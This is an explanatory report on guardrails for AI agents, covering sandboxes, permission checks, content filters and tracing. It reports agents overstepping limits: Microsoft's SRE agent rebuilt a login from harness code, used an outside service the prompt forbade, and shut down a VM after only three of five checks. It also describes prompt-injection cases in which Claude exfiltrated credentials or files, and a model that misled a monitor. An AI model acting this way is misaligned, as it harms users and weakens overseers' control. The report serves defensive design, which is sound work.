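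Web requests fall in between because they have some structure. OpenShell, the isolation system from the earlier example of the shop's refund, can let an agent read from an address but not delete anything there, according to Red Hat, which ships it as a developer preview. When OpenShell refuses a connection, it returns a message that names the missing rule and explains how to propose one. The agent can then draft a narrow rule for a developer to approve or reject. This gives an agent with a legitimate need a way to request access, but it adds to the requests that somebody has to read.

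Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that people paid less attention to each permission request the more they saw. Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. When Anthropic added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely, the number of requests fell by 84%, so users could give each remaining one more thought.

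Another way to reduce the number of approval prompts is to let a classifier decide which actions to allow. Claude Code's auto mode, which does this, wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but lets through about 17% of actions that go further than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using it inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Rules that software can decide on its own take very little time to check. amabito measured about 11 microseconds for veronica-core's check, using a stand-in for the model. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median of 12.4 milliseconds for a system that compares each proposed change to cloud infrastructure with the infrastructure's actual state. The paper cites 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, which also signs a record of every decision.

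These systems do different amounts of work, so their figures can't be used to rank them. amabito estimates that a typical model call takes 0.5 to 5 seconds, so even an extra 53 milliseconds lengthens a call by only 1% to 11%. In He and Yu's own benchmark, the policy rules caught 93% of the unsafe requests. A second check caught the rest by testing whether each request was consistent with the reason the model gave for it.

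### Isolation, networks and credentials

A permission check covers the tool call but not everything the tool does once it is running. If the tool runs a script, the script can open files and connections that don't appear in the call's arguments.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have protected the credentials.

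The four common ways to set such limits differ mainly in how much the agent shares with the machine it runs on. The kernel, the core of the operating system, matters most. It carries out every request to open a file or a connection, and a flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape its sandbox. The ratings below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Technology | How it separates the agent | Strength | Cost in speed |
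| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel restricts which files and addresses an ordinary process can use | Good | Very low |
| Container | The agent gets its own view of files, processes and network, but shares the host's kernel | Depends on the setup | Low |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A separate program handles most requests before they reach the host's kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
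| Virtual machine, including microVMs | The agent gets its own kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the separation | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

How much isolation slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. gVisor barely slows pure calculation, but a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Firecracker, a well-known one, starts in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, so the "high" in the table may overstate the overhead for a small agent.

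Anthropic uses a different technology to contain Claude in each of its products. On the chat website, Claude runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's machines. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's computer and asks the developer about exceptions. Claude Cowork, which is for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge whether a shell command is safe.

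Whichever technology a team picks, the network should be closed by default. The strictest arrangement in Anthropic's guide gives a container no network, only a local channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy holds a list of permitted addresses, adds the credentials and logs the traffic. A weaker arrangement leaves the network open and sets an environment variable that points programs to the proxy, but some programs don't use it. For example, the standard function for web requests in Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system, ignores the variable unless a developer turns support on.

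Common defaults are looser than this. Red Hat (2026) points out that Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers in bulk, can't filter traffic by domain name on its own. By default, Kubernetes also gives every group of containers a token for the cluster's controls. Most agents don't need this token, and an attacker could use it to move to other machines.

A list of permitted addresses can allow more than it seems to. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply an attacker's key and get Claude to upload the user's other files with it. Because the upload went to a permitted address, the proxy that checks outgoing traffic let it through to the attacker's account at Anthropic. Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only the key issued to Cowork's virtual machine. It also advises treating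 each permitted address as permission for everything a program can do there.

Agents and attackers sometimes escape from sandboxes through flaws in the kernel, the proxy or the setup. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* found that only 4.7% of 85 papers on agent security dealt with weaknesses in how agents act, a category that includes sandbox escapes.

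### How strong a limit is

Vendors call all of these technologies sandboxes, which makes products hard to compare. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a common scale from 0 to 4 and rates seven things separately, including isolation, network limits and credential handling. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels as follows.

| Score | Level | Meaning | Example |
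| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | An ordinary process with all the user's rights |
| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's process can ignore the limit or get around it | A proxy set through an environment variable |
| 2 | Software-enforced | Separate software enforces the limit, and only an operator outside can change it | A basic container |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and not even the operator can loosen it during the session | A filter on requests to the kernel |
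| 4 | Structural | The thing to protect is not in the sandbox at all, or hardware separates it | No network device, or keys that stay in an outside proxy |

A list of forbidden commands scores 1, for the reason shown in the `rm` example. A microVM scores 4 for isolation and gVisor scores 3. Anthropic is more cautious and says that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the software that manages them.

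Separate scores are useful because a product can be strong in one respect and weak in another. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in microVMs, gets a 4 for isolation but a 1 for credentials, which the agent can read as environment variables. An agent on E2B would struggle to break into the host, but it could send those credentials to any destination the network rules allow.

The taxonomy suggests combining products and taking the higher score for each item. The combined score is too high unless both products cover the same traffic, because a strict proxy adds no protection against a program that can bypass it.

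The scale also leaves out things that matter to someone building a stack. The taxonomy's "resource limits" cover processor time, memory and disk space, but not spending on model calls. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder says the scale doesn't cover what happens after a limit fails, such as replacing stolen credentials. Nearly all the published scores come from reading documentation rather than testing the products. georgebuilds describes the first version as awaiting review.

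### Whether the limiter can sit inside the agent's process

Computer security has an older standard for judging an enforcement point. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. It must be tamperproof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

veronica-core is a library that runs inside the agent's own process, and it falls short of the standard on tampering. If the model can only pick from a fixed list of tools, it has no way to reach the library's counters. If one of the tools runs Python in the same process, the model's code can change the budget from $1 to $1,000. The library can detect changes to a signed policy file, but a signature on a file doesn't protect the numbers in memory. The project's own documentation describes its containment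 as in-process only.

The veronica-core library also doesn't intercept every call. It wraps functions that a developer chooses, or replaces parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic software development kits, so a script that contacts the provider directly bypasses it. Claude Code once had a similar gap. It read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so an attacker could put a command in those settings that ran before any check was in place. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait to read the settings until the user agrees to trust the project.

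The evidence on size is mixed. The central task needs little code, and Khan found that a four-line Python counter kept a single agent within its cap as reliably as the full Rust library. But veronica-core also has more than 80 types of rule and adapters for a dozen integrations. Its developer reports over 6,100 tests and four security audits that led to more than 130 corrections, which is extensive checking for an open-source library but not the complete analysis Anderson had in mind.

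An in-process limiter is still worth having, because most of the overruns in Khan's catalogue were accidents, such as retry loops, rather than attempts to bypass a limit. But for an agent that can run its own code, the limit belongs in a gateway outside the sandbox. If only the gateway holds the provider's key, a script that contacts the provider directly can't authenticate.

Microsoft's engineers describe a drawback of moving the limit outside. A typical gateway records spending by key, so its records don't show how much each of an agent's runs spent. A team can get around this by attaching an identifier to each run or giving each run its own key.

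### A year of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft learned where to set limits on its Azure SRE Agent partly from first setting them in the wrong place. The agent investigates faults in companies' cloud systems and can act on them. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by the engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, looks back on a year of running it and describes four incidents. At least two came from tests, and none involved an attacker.

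| What the agent did | What made it possible | What Microsoft changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its GitHub token expired, so it rebuilt the login procedure from the harness's source code, had a researcher complete the login and saved the new tokens | The harness's files were on the same machine as the agent's tools | Tools now run in a microVM, away from the harness and the credentials |
| It couldn't read a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the internet | Only the prompt forbade this | The network is closed by default |
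| It found a customer's credential in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | Raw tool output went straight to the model | A filter removes secrets from tool output, so far only in an internal pilot |
| It shut down a virtual machine after three of the five required safety checks | The logging service failed, and the action took a path that the approval policy didn't cover | Every change needs approval, while Microsoft develops a finer check |

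The agent was trying to do its job each time. In the GitHub case, the harness was supposed to control the agent's access, but it sat where the agent could read it and copy what it did. Microsoft considered adding better checks to the same machine but rejected the idea, because an agent that can inspect a check can also change or bypass it. Microsoft thus arrived at Anderson's rule against tampering through its own mistakes.

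Microsoft also had to let tools log in without giving them anything worth stealing. A closed network doesn't solve this, because the agent needs to reach GitHub, where a stolen GitHub token is useful. Programs such as `git` still request a credential in the normal way, but they receive a placeholder. A proxy outside the microVM exchanges it for a real, short-lived credential. The exchange is allowed only for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a placeholder for pushing code to one repository can't be used for any other and stops working after a single use.

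If everyone in a company shares one agent with one set of rights, a junior employee can ask it to do things that the employee isn't allowed to do. To prevent this, Microsoft uses each caller's role to decide which tools and credentials the agent gets before the model starts work. The agent can have fewer rights than the caller but never more.

A team that buys the product should check its settings rather than rely on the engineers' account alone. In its network documentation from June 2026, two months before that account, Microsoft listed unrestricted access as the default. It described this mode as suitable for short-lived tests and recommended a stricter one for production. Microsoft's security overview is also unclear about credentials. One passage says that a separate service issues a token to the tool's process, while another says that the tool's code never handles tokens.

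Even after the redesign, Microsoft recently found two gaps. An agent could reach a blocked action through a route that skipped the check, and a tool server could expand what it offered without notice after a team had approved it. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps.

The virtual machine shutdown is the hardest of the four incidents to prevent. The agent was allowed to shut machines down, and it stole nothing and sent no data anywhere. When the logging service failed, it relied on an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe and treated this one as the same. The gateway could have stopped it with a rule that refused every shutdown without five passed checks on record. With only three on record, the failure of the logging service would have blocked the action. But such a rule covers only conditions that somebody has thought of and written down. If all five checks had passed and another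 team still needed the machine, the gateway would have allowed the shutdown.

For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions. This is safe but slow, and it treats restarting a test machine the same as restarting a critical one. Microsoft is developing a finer check that would weigh the operation, its target and how current the evidence is, and would send only doubtful cases to a person. Because this check would have to judge each case, it could also make mistakes.

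Budgets can't measure correctness either. TokenOps can stop a run at $2, but it can't check whether the $1.90 already spent produced a correct answer. Its developers say that check requires a model acting as a judge. They keep such a model out of the enforcement path because they don't want the system being controlled to decide whether it should stop.

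## Content guardrails: filtering prompts and replies

Microsoft's engineers could keep a judging model out of the decision to stop a run because checking a budget takes only arithmetic. Arithmetic can't determine whether a reply is abusive or gives dangerous advice, so a content guardrail usually needs a model to decide what to block. The model will sometimes be wrong, and much of the work of running a guardrail is deciding which mistakes to accept.

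### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filters match patterns. To find card numbers, a filter can look for 16 digits in a row and then check whether the last digit is correct, since card issuers calculate it from the other 15. This takes microseconds and needs no model. A random 16-digit number passes the check one time in ten, so if a shop's parcel numbers have 16 digits, the filter will mask about a tenth of them by mistake.

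Pattern matching is much worse at judging what text means. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for cleaning training data, including word lists, with three trained guardrails. Three of the filters agreed only weakly with any of the guardrails. The filters tended to miss harm involving privacy, intellectual property and politics. The paper also cites earlier evidence that such word lists remove harmless writing by sex educators and ordinary mentions of body parts.

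A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) starts from a detailed written policy and pairs harmful texts with similar harmless ones, so that the model learns to tell them apart. The trained filter returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and the policy category that fits best. Such a verdict is usually based on a score between 0 and 1, and the team chooses the threshold above which a text counts as harmful.

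The third kind of filter is a general-purpose language model that receives the policy and the text in a prompt. A team can change its policy by editing a sentence, while a classifier usually needs new training. But the results can depend heavily on the set-up. In tests for *AgentTrust*, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, judged 300 agent actions. It wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless actions when given a short safety prompt, and 96.2% when run inside NeMo Guardrails, a framework for chatbot checks that NVIDIA released in 2023. *AgentTrust* attributes the difference to NeMo's chatbot design, but the NeMo test also used a prompt written for the study, so the result is weak evidence about the framework in normal use.

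Some filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same model on the same data with and without this step. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on F1, a scale up to 100 that rewards a filter for catching harmful texts and penalises it for wrong flags. A classifier a third of the size scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation. When Na had a reasoning filter redo its reasoning, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict was mostly settled before the filter wrote its reasoning. The written reasons may still help a person reviewing the decision.

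### Where the filter sits

A team that runs its own agent loop can put filters at the same four points as Microsoft's Foundry: the user's input, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. Retrieved text, such as the shop's returns policy, usually arrives as a tool result. If outsiders can write some of that text, as with product reviews or support tickets, the filter has to check it before it reaches the model.

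Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, a post from the monitoring company Datadog, suggests checking tool results and final answers first, partly because each check adds delay. In a demonstration of Datadog's own filter, each check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and six checks in one turn added more than ten seconds. A team can hide some of this delay by checking the user's message while the model drafts its reply, provided that nothing leaves the system and no tool runs until the check has finished.

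A filter's position also determines how much context it gets. In Amazon's managed service for agents, code that a developer attaches to a tool receives the arguments of the current call but not the conversation, so a filter there can't judge whether the call fits the customer's request. Replies can also be hard to judge without the conversation. "Yes, you can use both together" is harmless if the customer asked about two pans and dangerous if the question was about two cleaning products. For this reason, the classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic's work on filters for its own models, reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

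Streaming makes replies harder to filter. Most chat products show a reply word by word as the model writes it, but a filter that needs the whole reply has to hold it back until the model finishes. If the model writes 50 words a second, the customer would wait eight seconds to see any of a 400-word reply. A filter that checks and releases small pieces avoids this wait, but it may release the first half of a card number before it checks the second.

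A compromise is to hold back only the latest 50 words, which delays the reply by one second. This catches a card number, but if the harm emerges over several paragraphs, the customer will already have read some of them. It also takes more computation, because the filter has to reread the reply from the start to judge each new piece in context. Eight checks on a 400-word reply cover 1,800 words in total.

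OpenAI uses another method for GPT-5.6, according to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust. Small classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. Most users never notice. Only a company that runs the model itself can do this, because providers don't normally give customers the activations.

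Tool calls don't have this problem. The harness needs the complete call before it can run anything, so the filter can read all of it first.

### What current filters achieve

Two numbers describe a filter's accuracy: recall, the share of harmful texts it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells filters, measured both for 33 filters from 17 developers, along with delay and cost. The table lists some of the leading filters.

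| Filter | Kind | Text | Recall | False positive rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Trained classifier | Prompts | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | Prompts | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | Prompts | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Trained classifier | Replies | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
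| GPT-5.2 | General model | Replies | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | Replies | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |

The best classifiers and the best general models catch about the same share of harmful texts, but the typical classifier is about five times faster. Llama Guard 4, a descendant of the classifier Meta released in 2023, was tested but was not in the leading group.

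Each zero in the table comes from only 300 harmless texts. A filter that makes no mistakes on 300 texts could still wrongly flag up to about 1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000 in a million. The test also left out borderline cases, where a filter is most likely to go wrong.

Filters do much worse on harder texts. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26.05% of those from a much harder one, though larger versions of the filter did better. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested filters on finance, medicine and law, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, caught only 35.5% of the harmful prompts and 48.1% of the harmful replies. Filters also tend to do worse when people disguise their requests.

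A filter with a low false positive rate can still miss harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B, a small general model, raises few false alarms but passed a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. The statement contains no slur, and two other models flagged it. General models in the study flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average. The four dedicated classifiers flagged fewer, but they could miss more harmful texts outside the kinds of harm that their documentation covers.

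A filter's score can also depend on which model wrote the test texts. In the first run by Waibl and colleagues, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of the harmful texts, but the researchers were suspicious of the result because a related model had written some of them. After an unrelated model paraphrased those texts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. A buyer should ask which model wrote the examples behind a vendor's figures.

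### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million requests, of which 0.1% are bad. It catches 950 of the 1,000 bad requests but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or fewer than one in eleven. A person spending a minute on each flag would need about 182 hours to review them all.

Most of the filter's flags are wrong because good requests outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, not because the filter is unusually bad. Even a small error rate on good requests produces more false flags than there are bad requests. If 1% of requests were bad, about 49% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Published tests don't show this effect because harmful texts make up a much larger share of them than of real traffic. In the prompt test by Waibl and colleagues, 1,100 of the 1,400 prompts were harmful.

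Adding a second, more careful check for flagged requests helps a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses such a cascade to save computation. At the price in the table, having GPT-5.2 read all million texts would cost $950, but having it read only the 10,940 flagged ones would cost about $10. If the second check flags 95% of the bad requests it receives and 5% of the good ones, about 900 bad and 500 good requests remain flagged. Almost two-thirds of the flags are then correct, and overall recall falls only from 95% to 90%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a harmless request that the first check flagged is more likely than most harmless requests to be flagged by the second.

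### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the filter flag fewer good requests but miss more bad ones. The table shows four settings of an imaginary filter, again for a million requests of which 1,000 are bad.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Bad requests missed | Good requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
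| Low | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Very high | 60% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 86% |

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Moving from the low threshold to the high one adds 150 misses and removes 8,991 false alarms, or about 60 for each added miss. The high threshold is therefore better unless a miss does more than about 60 times as much harm as a false alarm.

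If a false alarm costs the shop $2 in staff time and a miss costs $50, the high threshold is the cheapest. Its mistakes cost about $12,000, compared with $22,500 at the low threshold and $20,200 at the very high one. If a miss costs $500 instead, the low threshold is the cheapest.

By the same reasoning, blocking a text is worthwhile when the chance that it is bad, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is good, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. At $50 per miss and $2 per false alarm, the shop should block any text with more than a 3.8% chance of being bad (2 divided by 52).

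A filter whose scores were accurate on a test set will overstate the chance that a text is harmful if harmful texts are rarer in real traffic than in the test. Suppose half the texts in the test are harmful and a text correctly scores 0.5. That text is as typical of harmless texts as of harmful ones, so in traffic where 0.1% of texts are harmful, its chance of being harmful is only 0.1%. A team has to set the threshold on a sample of its own traffic or correct the scores for the different share of harmful texts.

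Some filters leave little room to adjust the threshold. Na found that the reasoning filter scored nearly all texts close to 0 or 1. At a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 10.1% of harmful texts, while the small classifier caught 44.8%, although the two had similar F1 scores. For a buyer who needs few false alarms, recall at a fixed false positive rate is a more useful measure than F1.

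The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does after a flag. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of Astra, a model with strong hacking skills, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI warns that they can also interrupt legitimate work, even work that seems unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. A false alarm may delay a ChatGPT or Codex user by a few seconds but make an API user lose a whole night's run, which is a reason to use different thresholds for the two groups.

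A filter's misses matter more when a single one is enough to do harm, as with a leaked card number. OpenAI expects that someone who wanted to build a biological weapon with a model's help would need repeated, tailored answers over many steps, so it worries less about one reply that gets past one layer. If a filter had an independent 60% chance of catching each request, ten in a row would get through about once in 10,000 attempts. The real chance is higher because one person's requests tend to resemble each other, but even a filter with modest recall can be useful against a long project.

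False alarms are much easier to measure in live traffic than misses. Reviewers can read the flagged requests and count the good ones. To find misses at the low threshold, they would have to read the requests the filter passed, and only about one in 20,000 of those is bad. They therefore have to measure recall on a test set of known bad cases.

### Filters that read tool calls

Even a filter with perfect recall would miss harm that isn't in the text. If the shop's agent emailed "Your refund is on its way" to all 40,000 customers, the shop would have a serious problem, but a filter that checks each email separately would pass every one, because the same email sent to one customer is fine. Such a filter also can't detect that a run has spent its budget, because no single prompt or reply contains the total.

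Some filters deal with part of this by reading tool calls. AgentTrust, a system by the independent researcher Chenglin Yang, sits between an agent and its tools and gives each proposed action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. An action with a warning still runs, while one marked for review waits for a person or a second policy. Its 170 rules detect dangerous patterns, such as a command that gives everyone write access to a folder, and the system can suggest a safer version. An LLM judge can also assess actions the rules haven't blocked.

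Yang tested the system with and without the judge on two sets of actions.

| Test set | Set-up | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 actions | Rules only | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| 300 actions | Rules and judge | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |
| 630 actions | Rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2.0 ms |
| 630 actions | Rules and judge | 4.8% | 0.3% | 8.6 ms |

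The judge catches most of the dangerous actions that the rules miss, but it also flags more routine work. Based on the figures for the larger set, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would get 21 flags from the rules alone and 48 with the judge.

The delay of 8.6 milliseconds is misleading because more than half of the 630 actions were dangerous, and the rules blocked most of those immediately, without calling the judge. Checks that used the judge took about 1.6 seconds on average. In ordinary use, nearly all actions are harmless, so nearly all would have to wait that long.

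The accuracy figures are probably also higher than a new user would get, because Yang added rules after seeing which of the 630 actions the system got wrong and then tested it on the same actions.

AgentTrust also looks for dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. This could catch harm that isn't visible in any single action. But the tests evaluated each action separately, so switching off the sequence check made no difference to the results, and its value is unknown.

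AgentTrust's judge is a content guardrail, and its rules are permission checks. But its record of each action has no separate field for the caller's identity, so a rule that customers can get refunds only on their own orders belongs in the gateway.

Unlike Amazon's gateway, AgentTrust by default allows a call that no rule covers if it finds nothing suspicious, but teams can change this. If the judge can't be reached or the checker crashes, AgentTrust sends the action for review instead of letting it through.

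If permission checks cover every condition a team can state as a rule, the filter only has to handle free text, such as the wording of an email or a script the agent has just written.

### A limit from cryptography

Better training can improve a prompt filter, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no fast filter can work. In the proof, a prompt contains a harmful instruction locked with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

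In a standard puzzle of this kind, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The maker has a shortcut because only the maker knows the two primes whose product is *n*.

For example, suppose *n* is 77 and the puzzle is to start with 2 and square ten times, which amounts to raising 2 to the power 1,024. The solver has to do all ten squarings to get the answer, 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so can multiply 6 by 10 to get 60 and replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. Since 2⁴ is 16, the maker gets the same answer almost at once. A real puzzle uses enormous primes and far more squarings.

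The theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot see the model's internals. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message among them, that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

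A second theorem covers replies and applies even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither can directly check whether a reply is harmful, which could be true of a complex business plan whose harm appears only when someone carries it out.

The two theorems rule out a guarantee that a filter outside the model will work for every model. They don't predict how often an ordinary filter fails on ordinary traffic, so the measured recall of a filter such as Qwen3Guard still stands. The first theorem doesn't cover classifiers that read activations, because they have access to the model's internals. Nor do the theorems affect spending caps or closed networks, which apply whether or not anyone has recognised the prompt as harmful.

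## Observability: recording what the agent did

When a filter misses a harmful prompt or a permission check allows a refund it should have blocked, the team needs the trace of the run to work out what happened.

### A trace of the late refund

This is a simplified trace of the refund on day 41. The costs are based on assumed model prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

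| Span | Inside | Operation | Start | Duration | Tokens in / out | Cost | Arguments and result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | `invoke_agent` | 0.0 s | 6.0 s | 9,600 / 260 | $0.0327 | The whole run |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` | 0.0 s | 1.2 s | 1,800 / 40 | $0.0060 | Model requests the order |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool lookup_order` | 1.2 s | 0.1 s | – | – | Order 4821: grinder, $180, bought 41 days ago |
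| 4 | 1 | `chat` | 1.3 s | 1.1 s | 2,000 / 40 | $0.0066 | Model requests the returns policy |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool read_policy` | 2.4 s | 0.1 s | – | – | Returns accepted for 30 days |
| 6 | 1 | `chat` | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 2,800 / 60 | $0.0093 | Model requests a refund |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool process_refund` | 4.0 s | 0.6 s | – | – | Order 4821, $180: processed |
| 8 | 7 | `permission_check` | 4.0 s | 0.01 s | – | – | $180, role "refund-agent": allowed |
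| 9 | 1 | `chat` | 4.6 s | 1.4 s | 3,000 / 120 | $0.0108 | Reply to the customer |

In a real trace, the span numbers would be long random identifiers, and all nine spans would also share one trace identifier. The input grows from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens because the harness resends the whole conversation with every model call. Input makes up 88% of this run's cost.

The trace narrows down the cause of the mistake. Both lookups worked, so the order database wasn't at fault. The model's input included the purchase date and the 30-day limit when it requested the refund. Without the last column, though, an engineer would see nine spans, no errors and a cost of three cents, and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

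### The OpenTelemetry conventions

All the operation names in the table except `permission_check` come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs. Many products can read it, so a team can record with one company's tool and view the traces in another's. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define standard fields for details such as the requested model, the model that answered, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. They have no field for the price of a model call, so other software must calculate it from the tokens. They also have no standard name for a permission check. The shop can make one up, but another vendor will probably choose a different name.

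The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not published an official release there by August 21. The monitoring company OpenObserve considers the fields for model calls mature enough for production dashboards, while those for agents are still changing. Older recording tools are supposed to keep using the old field names until a developer switches them over. Two products that support OpenTelemetry can therefore record the same thing under different names, so a buyer should ask which version of the conventions each one uses.

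By default, tools that follow the conventions don't record prompts, replies, tool arguments or tool results. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one line of code is enough to start tracing calls made with OpenAI's Python library, but a developer has to turn on the recording of prompts and replies separately. A team that adds only that line may find out after its first incident that it has no record of either. Other products record more. For example, MLflow, the tracing tool that Red Hat ships as a developer preview, captures prompts, the model's reasoning, tool requests and responses. The easiest way for a team to check what it records is to open one of its own traces.

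### What to record

A team can safely record identifiers, times, token counts and permission decisions for every run, since they take little space and contain little personal data. Recording text requires more care, and OpenTelemetry describes three patterns for it. The default is to record no text. A team can also put the text on the spans, which suits test environments, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or a lot of traffic.

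### How many runs to read

Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. A team that read a random 1% of those runs would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, because each had a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, and 0.99⁶ is about 94%.

| Share of runs read | Runs read | Chance of reading at least one of the six | Chance of noticing one, if the reader recognises half |
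| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 26% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% | 73% |
| 100% | 141,006 | 100% | 98% |

The last column matters because reading a run doesn't always reveal the fault. Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The column is also too optimistic because it assumes misjudgements are independent. Four of the six runs were attacks on the same company in the same exercise, and a reader who misjudged one would probably misjudge the others.

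Reviewers can also find one incident and miss others. The malicious package on PyPI came from a single run, so a 10% sample of runs had a 10% chance of including it.

Random samples work well for common faults. If one run in 50 had a fault, the 1% sample would contain about 28 examples. For rare and serious faults, it is better to search every record with a method that uses little compute and read only what it flags. The first pass of Anthropic's later search sent about 2% of the transcripts to the second.

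Such a search requires the team to have stored every run, so it should sample only when choosing which runs to read. If storing everything costs too much, the team can keep all the runs that contain a risky tool call and a sample of the rest. It has to choose after the run, because at the start the software has the model's name but no information about what the agent will do.

### How long to keep records, and who may read them

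Records of an agent's actions have to be kept for longer than it takes to discover a fault. In late July, Anthropic found incidents from April, and in August it found one from January. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost the January run and perhaps some of the April ones.

Companies keep records for very different lengths of time. SafePrompt, a prompt-checking service, states in *Security & Trust* that it never stores the text of prompts it considers safe and deletes the text of blocked ones after 24 hours. Amigo, whose platform handles call recordings and health data, keeps transcripts and audit logs for 2,190 days (six years) by default. Its documentation describes these retention policies as "currently advisory", so customers should check whether the data is actually deleted. NeuralTrust gives each record a fixed expiry date when writing it. A team can also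 set different periods for different data, for example keeping text for three months and everything else for two years.

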